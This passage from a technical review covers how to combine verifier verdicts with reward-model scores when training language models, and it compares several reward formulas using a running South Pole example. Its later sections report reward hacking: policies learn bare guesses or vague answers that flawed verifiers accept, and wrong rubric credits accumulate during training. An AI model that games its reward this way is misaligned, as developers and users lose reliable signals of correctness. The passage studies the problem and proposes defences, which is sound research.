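Sampling more answers per prompt gives more pairs, but they may not be better ones. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, two samples per problem gave 5,246 pairs and an average score of 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 17.9 before training. Sixteen samples gave 16,241 pairs and a score of 20.7. The drop is small, but tripling the data did not improve the score.

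Their own method samples only two solutions. If both are wrong, the policy receives one of them along with the correct answer and writes a corrected version, which is then paired with the original as the preferred answer. This method scored 22.2. For the South Pole question, the policy could rewrite C to credit Amundsen, so the two answers would differ in little except the false claim. But a correction may include facts that the policy hadn't learned, the same risk that Lin and colleagues found with looked-up biographies.

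### Pairs from question-answering datasets

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al., 2025) built preference pairs from MS MARCO, a public dataset of search questions with retrieved passages. Several models answered each question from its passages, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled whether each answer addressed the question and whether it agreed with the passages. A winning answer had to do both, and a losing answer failed at least one. When the passages did not contain the answer, the winner said so and the loser attempted an answer anyway. *RAGferee* used 4,000 pairs to train reward models that read the passages along with the answer.

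They tested the models on ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers to compare using a supplied text. Their largest model, with 24 billion parameters, chose the better answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best existing reward model of the same type. Most of the gain came from a few areas. Accuracy was much higher on questions that the text could not answer (81.6% against 23.2%), but lower on the completeness of summaries (65.3% against 69.7%). A version trained without supplied texts scored only 56.9% overall, so the preference labels alone were not enough.

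The result was reversed on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where the 24-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% and the same existing model scored 74.1%. Coman and colleagues suspect that this benchmark mostly tests general preferences, since the existing model lost only four points when they removed the passages. But their pairs also never compared two answers that were both relevant and accurate, so their models had little chance to learn which of two good answers is better. This supports dividing the work as a restricted comparison does, with a model trained on such pairs as the verifier and an ordinary reward model ranking the answers it accepts. Coman and colleagues have not tested whether their models improve a policy in training.

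### Abstention and length in the legal dataset

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* shows how preference pairs can teach a reward model something the developer did not intend. Its 100 questions concern criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with six sets of ten passages, and three of the sets included the passage needed to answer it. Four models answered from each set, and a language model labelled the answers on the four ordered criteria. When the needed passage was missing, answers were judged only on the decision to abstain. The first criterion decided most of the 1,220 resulting preferences.

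| Deciding criterion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether the model answered or abstained | 957 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In these 957 pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100, so a reward model could easily rely on length instead of the passages. Training on the pairs raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a general language model used here to score answers, from 59.3% to only 61.9%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the abstentions and losing answers to match the winning answers in length while keeping their faults. Training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 84.9%.

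The test set also included rewritten answers, so the model may have learned to recognise the rewriting. Results on American law are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about housing statutes, and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar-exam questions, although the second gain is within the margin of error. No legal expert checked the labels, but with labels from three other language models, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed.

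When the passages contain the answer, this hierarchy ranks any attempt to answer above an abstention before comparing faithfulness. Given a passage about Amundsen, C would beat "I don't know", whereas a restricted comparison would rank "I don't know" above C. A developer who uses these criteria for factual questions should therefore put the factual check first.

### Adding preference and factuality scores

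*Agentic Reward Modeling* adds the results of its checks to the reward model's score instead of using them to filter answers. Its implementation, RewardAgent, first selects the checks a prompt needs. The factuality check compares two answers at a time. A language model lists where their claims differ, writes search queries about those differences, gathers evidence from the web or its own knowledge, and scores both answers. This check needs no reference, so it can run in live use.

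The total gives equal weight to the preference score and each check, so the outcome depends on their scales. Adding a factuality score of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one to the South Pole scores would give B 2.8, C 2.6 and A 2.0. Best-of-five would correctly return B, but C would still be the winner in a preference pair with A.

The combination still improved on the reward model ArmoRM alone, raising average accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and a new test of instruction-following from 56.5% to 72.5%. Evidence from the model's memory worked slightly better than evidence from web search, which scored 70.3%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. The combination also improved best-of-32 selection on trivia questions.

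The researchers used both systems to build training pairs. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and each system paired the answer it scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Before training, Zephyr scored 54.8% on TriviaQA. DPO on ArmoRM's pairs lowered this to 51.6%, while DPO on pairs from a version of RewardAgent built on small open models raised it slightly, to 55.3%. Most of the difference between the two trained models on trivia therefore came from avoiding the drop caused by training on preference scores alone.

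## Restricting the reward during reinforcement learning

Filtering and preference pairs both use answers that the policy has already written. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, and GRPO needs a single reward for each, so the developer has to combine the verifier's result with the reward model's score.

Below, $v$ is the verdict (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and $r$ is the reward model's score. The examples use the fuller South Pole reference, so the verifier accepts A, B and D and rejects C and E.

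### Formulas for combining the verdict and the score

The simplest formula is a weighted sum,

$$R = r + wv.$$

As in the RewardAgent example, a weight of 1 puts B first but leaves false answers above A. To put every accepted answer above every rejected one, $w$ must exceed the largest lead a rejected answer has over an accepted one, which is 2.2 here (C over D). Reward-model scores have no upper limit, so no fixed weight is certain to be large enough for every prompt. A very large weight also shrinks the differences between accepted answers' advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At $w = 3$, B's advantage is 1.49 higher than D's. At $w = 20$, it is only 0.15 higher, so the reward model has little influence on which true answers the policy learns to write.

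Multiplying the two numbers, $R = vr$, requires no weight, but the resulting order depends on where the reward model's scores have their zero, which is arbitrary. With the current scores, B gets 1.8, A gets 1.0, D gets 0.4, and C and E get zero, which is the right order. An equally valid reward model could give every answer 2 points less. The products would then be −0.2 for B, −1.0 for A and −1.6 for D, while C and E would stay at zero. Training would push the policy towards C and E, the two false answers, although neither the verifier nor the reward model's ranking had changed.

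A hard gate avoids this error by making the reward for accepted answers positive before it applies the verdict. Let $q$ be the score rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is then

$$R = v\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q],$$

where $\alpha$ is the least that an accepted answer can earn. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use a reward of this form with $\alpha = 0.6$, although their $q$ comes from a language model's rating of the reasoning. Binary RAR can be seen as a hard gate with $\alpha = 1$, which leaves out quality altogether.

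A soft gate gives some reward to answers that are partly right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, replaces the verdict with a correctness grade $f$ between 0 and 1 and uses

$$R = f + f\sigma(f)\,q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and $q$ stands for whatever else the developer wants to reward. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for quality, and the quality term counts for more as $f$ rises. Suppose a graded check gives A, B and D a grade of 1, C a grade of 0, and E, which gets two facts right and one wrong, 0.67. E then earns 1.03 and D earns 1.00. Many readers would agree that E is more useful than "an explorer, early last century", but this order breaks the rule that accepted answers always rank above rejected ones.

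Ranking the accepted answers discards the sizes of their scores. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an accepted answer one point for each accepted answer ranked below it and half a point for each tie, then divides the total by the number of other accepted answers. The method subtracts the average of these values, so they lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds the result to the verdict. Answers B, A and D get 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and C and E get 0. An accepted answer can never earn less than 0.5, whatever scale the reward model uses.

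HERO, the method from Tao and colleagues, keeps the relative sizes of the scores but confines them to two narrow bands. It calls this stratified normalisation:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta_1 + 2\delta_1 q_1 & \text{if } v = 1,\\ -\delta_0 + 2\delta_0 q_0 & \text{if } v = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $q_1$ is the score rescaled from 0 to 1 among the accepted answers, and $q_0$ is the score rescaled the same way among the rejected ones. When $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ are both 0.05, accepted answers get a reward between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05.

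The table gives each answer's reward under these formulas, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Formula | A | B | C (false) | D | E (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1.0 (−0.75) | 1.8 (+0.25) | 2.6 (+1.25) | 0.4 (−1.50) | 2.2 (+0.75) |
| Verifier alone | 1 (+0.82) | 1 (+0.82) | 0 (−1.22) | 1 (+0.82) | 0 (−1.22) |
| Weighted sum, $w = 1$ | 2.0 (−0.41) | 2.8 (+1.22) | 2.6 (+0.82) | 1.4 (−1.63) | 2.2 (0.00) |
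| Hard gate, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.71 (+0.76) | 0.85 (+1.16) | 0 (−1.19) | 0.60 (+0.46) | 0 (−1.19) |
| Soft gate | 1.20 (+0.52) | 1.47 (+1.06) | 0 (−1.89) | 1.00 (+0.12) | 1.03 (+0.18) |
| Ranking within the accepted set | 1.0 (+0.69) | 1.5 (+1.54) | 0 (−1.03) | 0.5 (−0.17) | 0 (−1.03) |
| HERO, both bands ±0.05 | 0.99 (+0.80) | 1.05 (+0.92) | 0.05 (−1.12) | 0.95 (+0.72) | −0.05 (−1.32) |

Under the weighted sum, training makes C more likely and the short correct answer less likely. The hard gate, the ranking and HERO all make both false answers less likely, but HERO rewards D almost as much as B, whereas the ranking makes D slightly less likely. A developer who wants to discourage vague answers would prefer the ranking, or a hard gate with a smaller $\alpha$.

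### Why sums drift towards the easier reward

A policy can raise the sum of two rewards by improving either one, and training tends to improve whichever is easier. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with mathematics problems in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They averaged two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a response shorter than 200 tokens. Short correct solutions to these problems exist, so the two rewards do not conflict. But Qwen3-4B ended up writing nine-token responses that contained only a guess. It solved 22% of the held-out problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63% for the same model trained on correctness alone.

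A worked solution earns less reward on average than a bare guess, because the guess always gets the reward for brevity, while the solution gets the reward for correctness only when it succeeds. In a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected updates lead to the easier behaviour under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one. This happens even if the policy is initially more likely to produce the harder behaviour.

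Even when the easier reward had a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the other, the model solved only 21% of the problems. This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two are short. The short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1, because the division removes the weight. Other runs rewarded negative final answers, which are rarely correct. In those runs, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were safe for Qwen3-4B but not for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 4% of the problems.

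Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, is a hard gate. If $P$ is 1 for a correct answer and $Q$ is 1 for a short one, the reward is

$$R = P\,\frac{1 + \lambda Q}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer receives a reward of 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Qwen3-4B trained with this rule solved 58% of the problems. Its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, but its accuracy was five points lower, so the gate did not completely stop the second reward from reducing accuracy.

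Another experiment used a stricter rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. It failed as badly as the sum, at 22%. Careful solutions that ran over the limit received nothing, so most of the reward went to lucky guesses. A developer should therefore avoid using the reward model's score as a second pass/fail test. An accepted answer with a low score should still receive more reward than a rejected one.

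These second rewards were artificial and easy to earn, and the tasks were mathematics and programming. Raising a reward model's score is usually harder than lowering a token count. In factual training, passing the contradiction test may even be easier than raising the score, since a vague answer passes without the policy knowing much. The same reasoning would then predict that answers drift towards vagueness instead of falsehood, and a gate on the test's verdict would not stop that drift.

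Verma reports a similar failure on a task closer to factual question answering. He trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward combined F1 (here the word overlap between the answer and the reference), a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for wasteful searching. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, but the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,300, and doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse.

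Verma then applied the soft gate to every reward except F1, and the problem stopped. In a later comparison, an ungated run did not collapse but did worse than the gated one, while a run rewarded only for F1 collapsed. So the extra rewards were useful once the gate limited them. The practical benefit of a smooth gate is that it gives a nearly correct answer a higher reward than one that is far off. Verma argues that the gate must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. All these runs come from one practitioner, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

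His version of the gate can bring back the sign error. The penalties can make the gated term negative, but they don't apply to a wrong answer because its gate is closed. A fully correct answer would therefore score lower than a wrong one if its penalties exceeded its other rewards by about 1.4 points. Limiting the total penalty prevents this.

### A weighted sum for long factual answers

A weighted sum has nevertheless worked on open factual questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before writing long answers. VeriScore counted the claims in each answer ($T$) and those that web search supported ($F$). The reward was

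$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,p,$$

where $p$ is 1 if a language-model judge preferred the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format got −1. The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported, but the extra 1 in the denominator favours longer answers. A single supported claim earns 0.5, and 20 out of 20 earn 0.95. An answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", earns nothing from this term.

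The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of factual reasoning and then ran GRPO with several weightings. The results are averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
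| Support only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the preference term, the answers became more accurate but less helpful, partly because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. A preference weight of only 0.1 reversed the loss of helpfulness and lowered accuracy by less than two points. DPO on pairs chosen for their difference in factual accuracy reached a similar accuracy of 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time.

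Because the reward is a sum, the judge's preference can make up for unsupported claims. For example, an answer with 20 claims, all supported, gets a reward of 0.95 if the judge prefers the original model's answer. An answer with 20 claims, two of them unsupported, gets 0.96 if the judge prefers it to the original model's. At this weight, winning the comparison slightly outweighs the penalty for two unsupported claims.

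The model might have learned nothing from a strict gate that required support for every claim. It originally made about 46 claims per answer, and about half of them lacked support, so the gate would have rejected nearly every answer in each group of four. A gate that rejected only answers contradicting the reference would let more through. The graded term rewards reducing unsupported claims from 22 to 11, which is roughly what happened.

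The advantage formula may also have helped. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract the group's mean but do not divide by its standard deviation, so the contribution of a reward weighted at 0.1 stays small even when the answers are equally accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because an equally weighted sum in *Multi-Reward Hacking* also collapsed without the division. The preference judge was also probably harder to satisfy than a length limit. Neither study compared a sum with a gate on open factual answers, and no humans checked the factual results in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

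### Gates and rankings in reasoning tasks

H²R directly tests the gate, though on mathematical reasoning rather than open factual answers. Each training problem has three parts, each building on the one before, and the model sees solutions to the first two and tries to solve the third. A language model decides whether the attempt is correct by comparing it with a human-written solution. The attempt also receives a rating from 1 to 5 for its reasoning. A correct attempt earns a reward of 0.7 for the lowest rating and 1.0 for a rating of 4 or 5, and under the hard gate a wrong one earns 0.

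Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three versions of this reward.

| Treatment of wrong answers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard gate (no reward) | 45.65% |
| Soft gate (some reward allowed) | 41.30% |
| No gate (correctness and reasoning added together) | 39.13% |

Of the incorrect answers, 34.2% had a reasoning score of 3 or more, so training without a gate would have rewarded them substantially. Many of the questions ask for a proof of a stated result, so a model can copy the result and write invalid steps before it.

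The results are in the expected order, but the sample is tiny. The dataset has 151 problems and training used 105, which leaves 46. The three percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's lead over no gate is about three problems. That is a reason to try a hard gate, but it doesn't prove that one works better.

The ranking reward from Jia and colleagues is closer to a restricted comparison, because it ranks only the answers that pass the verifier. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about pictures and diagrams. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a program checked the final answers. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, then read all the accepted answers together and ranked their reasoning, allowing ties.

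The researchers wanted to correct a side effect of training on final answers alone. The model often gave the right final answer after reasoning that led to a different one. In one example, it derived −11, then wrote 10 in the answer box and received full reward. They therefore counted an answer as reliable only if it was correct and its reasoning supported it.

| Reward used in training | Correct | Correct and reliable |
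|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Verifier alone | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Verifier plus a model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Verifier plus a separate judge's score for each answer | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Verifier plus ranking of accepted answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on the verifier alone increased the number of correct answers but hardly changed the number of reliable ones. Ranking the accepted answers increased both, and it needed one call to the judge per question instead of eight. Separate judging added a score from 0 to 1 to the reward for every answer, including rejected ones, so a wrong answer with excellent reasoning could earn as much as a correct one with poor reasoning. Ranking instead excludes rejected answers and compares the others side by side. The experiment can't show which of these two changes produced the extra 2.4 points.

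The judge in this experiment read the full reasoning and looked for steps that did not support the conclusion. A reward model trained on human preferences might be worse at this. Its scores can be used in the same formula, but the results might differ.

### HERO

HERO adds a second step to stratified normalisation, which gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores are spread out. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt and $\bar s$ is a running average of this figure over training, the weight is

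$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(s-\bar s)}}.$$

The paper's main text uses weights between 0.5 and 2 with $k = 5$, while the appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with $k = 6$. The South Pole scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so if the running average were 0.5, the main text's settings would give the prompt a weight of about 1.7.

The published formula multiplies the rewards by this weight. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, the weight cancels out. The weight can have an effect only if training applies it to the advantages, as the paper's name for the step ("advantage reweighting") suggests, or leaves out the division. A developer who copies the formula should check that their training code does one of these.

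The idea behind the weight is that a wide spread of scores marks a difficult prompt, where answers differ in quality. This is plausible for a reward model trained on mathematics, but on factual questions a wide spread could also come from differences in style. The weight would then favour the prompts where style affects the scores most.

Tao and colleagues, who presented HERO at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared it with training on the verifier alone and on the reward model alone. They trained on 2,000 problems that a rule-based checker could mark, 2,000 that it could not mark reliably, or 1,000 of each. They divided the test sets the same way and used GPT-4o to mark the answers that were hard to check. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 48.2% on the easily checked tests and 47.1% on the others after some initial fine-tuning.

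| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

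HERO came first in every row, and again with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, where it led by about two to six points. Its lead was small when all the training problems were hard to check, and on one of the hard tests it scored slightly below the reward model alone (59.0% against 59.2%). Training on those problems with only the verifier left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before training, probably because the verifier rejected too many correct answers.

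Some of HERO's gain comes from making up for such rejections. When training used only a verifier and the easily checked problems, replacing the rule-based checker with a language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) raised the result on the hard tests from 57.1% to 62.5%, more than half of the way to HERO's 66.3%.

Tao and colleagues also tested plain weighted sums, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the verifier. The best of these scored 58.7% on the easily checked tests and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems. The verifier alone scored 58.3% and 61.0%, so adding the raw scores barely helped. HERO scored 62.0% and 73.2%. Using a reward model about ten times as large in HERO did no better overall, with 62.8% and 71.4%.

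The weighting step accounts for some of this gain. Without it, HERO scored 60.8% and 69.4%. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of more than five points, and the gain there could be chance.

### How well the reward model separates right from wrong

Tao and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's scores agree with the verifier's verdicts. They used the groups from one training step that contained both accepted and rejected answers. For each group they computed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random scores would give 0.5. Apart from ties, the AUROC equals one minus the inversion rate used earlier, with the verifier's verdicts in place of human labels.

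The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92. About 80% of the groups scored above 0.7, and 13.7% scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to guessing. The South Pole group would score 0 because every such pair in it is inverted.

This test supports using the reward model in mathematics, but it measures how well the model separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which is already the verifier's job. Within each of HERO's two bands, the reward model ranks answers that got the same verdict, and a high AUROC does not show that it can order two correct solutions by quality. A high AUROC does suggest that the reward model can pick out correct answers that the verifier rejected, because they should score well among the rejected answers. The mathematics reward model was trained largely on solutions with checkable answers, so its scores partly predict correctness, but a developer can't assume the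 same of a reward model trained on general preferences.

### Whether to rank rejected answers

In mathematics, most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers, which a strict restriction leaves unranked. Tao and colleagues report that grading only the rejected answers gave 61.4% on the easily checked tests and 68.4% on the hard ones. Their comparison scores, 59.4% and 62.2%, appear to be for grading only the accepted answers, as a strict restriction does. If so, the strict version scored only about one point higher than the verifier alone.

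The checker's mistakes help explain this. On the 750 hard-to-check answers described earlier, the most accurate rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. This implies that about a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. A reward model that scores these correct answers higher than the other rejected ones recovers some of the lost credit.

In the South Pole group, HERO gives C an advantage of −1.12 and E an advantage of −1.32. The reward model scores C higher, so training pushes harder against E, even though E is closer to the truth. If both rejected answers got a reward of zero, as under the strict restriction, training would push equally against both.

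The choice therefore depends on what the verifier rejects. If many rejected answers are correct and the reward model passes the inversion test, ranking them with it is likely to help. If most are false and the reward model favours fluent falsehoods, all rejected answers should get the same reward. A graded factual check could also rank the rejected answers by counting the claims in each that contradict the reference. This would place E above C without using the reward model.

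### When every answer gets the same verdict

Under a strict restriction, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if the verifier rejects every answer in the group. This is common on difficult prompts. With eight answers per group, it happens 19% of the time if 18.5% of answers pass, as on the hard prompt in the earlier sections, and 66% of the time if 5% pass.

HERO still trains on these groups, but its narrow band no longer limits the reward model's influence. The rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them back to full size. If the verifier rejected all five South Pole answers, their advantages would be the same as in the first row of the table, as if HERO had used the reward model alone. The same effect removed the small weights in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

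Tao and colleagues show how badly training can go when the reward model is the only source of reward. When they trained this way on problems with hard-to-check answers, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. They also list a MATH500 accuracy of 79.6% for this kind of training, presumably from an earlier checkpoint or a separate run. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy stayed near 80%. Their listed settings for Qwen3-4B-Base include no KL penalty to limit such a collapse.

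The developer can keep the band's limit by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do. In a group of rejected answers, no advantage would then exceed 0.1 in magnitude. In the mixed South Pole group, the advantages would range from −0.65 to +0.45, so the verdict would still matter much more than the score.

A developer who uses a strict restriction needs another way to train the policy on difficult prompts. Verma warns that a gate can stop all learning when nearly every answer fails, and recommends fine-tuning on good examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. H²R makes problems easier during training by showing the policy solutions to the earlier parts, but doesn't show them during testing. For a question of fact, the equivalent hint would often be the fact itself. Training with that hint carries the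 same risk as Lin and colleagues' training on looked-up biographies.

Under a strict restriction, the reward model alone decides between answers when the verifier accepts all of them, so its influence grows as training succeeds. If 60% of answers pass, all eight answers pass in fewer than 2% of groups, but if 95% pass, all eight pass in 66%. The developer should record how often whole groups are accepted and have people check some of those answers. If the judge ranks all the answers in such a group equally, the ranking reward gives no signal and the prompt has no effect.

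The largest advantages occur when the verifier accepts only one answer. With eight answers and the verdict as the reward, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, compared with 1 when the verifier accepts half of them. On the hard prompt, nearly half of the accepted answers were wrong, so some of the strongest updates in training would reinforce a wrong answer. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps here as well, because the two advantages become 0.88 and 0.5.

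The single accepted answer may also be "I don't know". Training would then make the policy much more likely to abstain on that prompt. This is good if the policy doesn't know the answer, but bad if a few more attempts would have found it. Sampling more answers before updating the policy helps distinguish the two cases.

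## How trained models exploit the factual check

A developer measures a verifier's error rates on the policy's current answers, but training then changes those answers. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the accepted ones all share some odd feature, training can make that feature common. The false-acceptance rate will then rise, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

The reward can also rise when the verifier makes no mistakes. A contradiction test correctly accepts vague or irrelevant answers, as well as false claims about points the reference doesn't cover. These failures look different in the policy's answers and need different fixes.

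| Failure | Example | What reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts a contradiction | "Scott reached the Pole before Amundsen's party, which arrived on 14 December 1911" | A second verifier, human labels | Correct or replace the verifier |
| The answer is too vague to contradict anything | "An explorer, early last century" | Refusal rate, correct claims per answer | Require key facts, lower the reward for refusing |
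| True but irrelevant padding | The right name and date, then six facts about penguins | Share of claims that are relevant | Score relevance separately |
| A false detail that the reference doesn't cover | The right name and date, plus a thirty-day march | Checks against outside sources | Extend the reference |

Labelling answers only as true or false will miss vagueness and padding, because those answers are true.

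### Wrong answers that the verifier accepts

In pilot runs for one vision-language model, the policy learned to give vague answers after more than 500 training iterations. It answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model verifiers accepted these answers, although the first doesn't give a count. In another run, flawed verifiers for some types of image question also lowered scores on science and mathematics tests, although the verifier for those subjects was good.

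Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such mistakes build up. Each prompt has a rubric, a list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

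| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

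The "wrongly credited" column gives the share of all judgements in which the verifier credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. The last column covers only criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 iterations earlier. It counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel models reject it, so it probably understates the problem. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three panel models rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria. Testing the verifier on the starting model's answers would not have predicted this.

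In that run, the training reward rose until near the end. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, an outside test with doctor-written rubrics, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed near there. Using a larger policy did not solve the problem, since policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini.

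Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or anything on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A developer can turn these categories into test cases for any verifier, such as an answer with the right name and the wrong date.

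The panel is an imperfect standard, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts on other answers about as well as the panel's members did. Each configuration also had only one training run. Still, HealthBench supports the main result without relying on the panel.

### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for this kind of decline. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 60% to 80% and $q$ from 20% to 45%. The share of correct answers then falls from 48% to 44%, although the reward rises by a third.

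With a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as they spread. In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong. These figures won't apply directly to a language model, but they suggest that hard prompts are most at risk. On the hard prompt used earlier, nearly half of the accepted answers were wrong before training began.

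The paper also proves that the training record alone isn't enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Two cases can have the same policy, prompts and verifier, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so the logs are the same and no calculation on them can distinguish the cases. Adding reward-model scores to the logs doesn't help, because the same answers get the same scores. To detect these errors, the developer needs some information about correctness from outside the training loop.

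The proposed remedy, projected audit correction, uses labels for some of the accepted answers. Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises acceptance fastest, and $h$ the direction that most increases the probability of the audited wrong answers. The method adds to each update

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This pushes against the audited errors but removes the part of the push that would change the rate at which acceptance grows. If the correction makes accepted errors less likely, correct answers must gain the same amount of probability.

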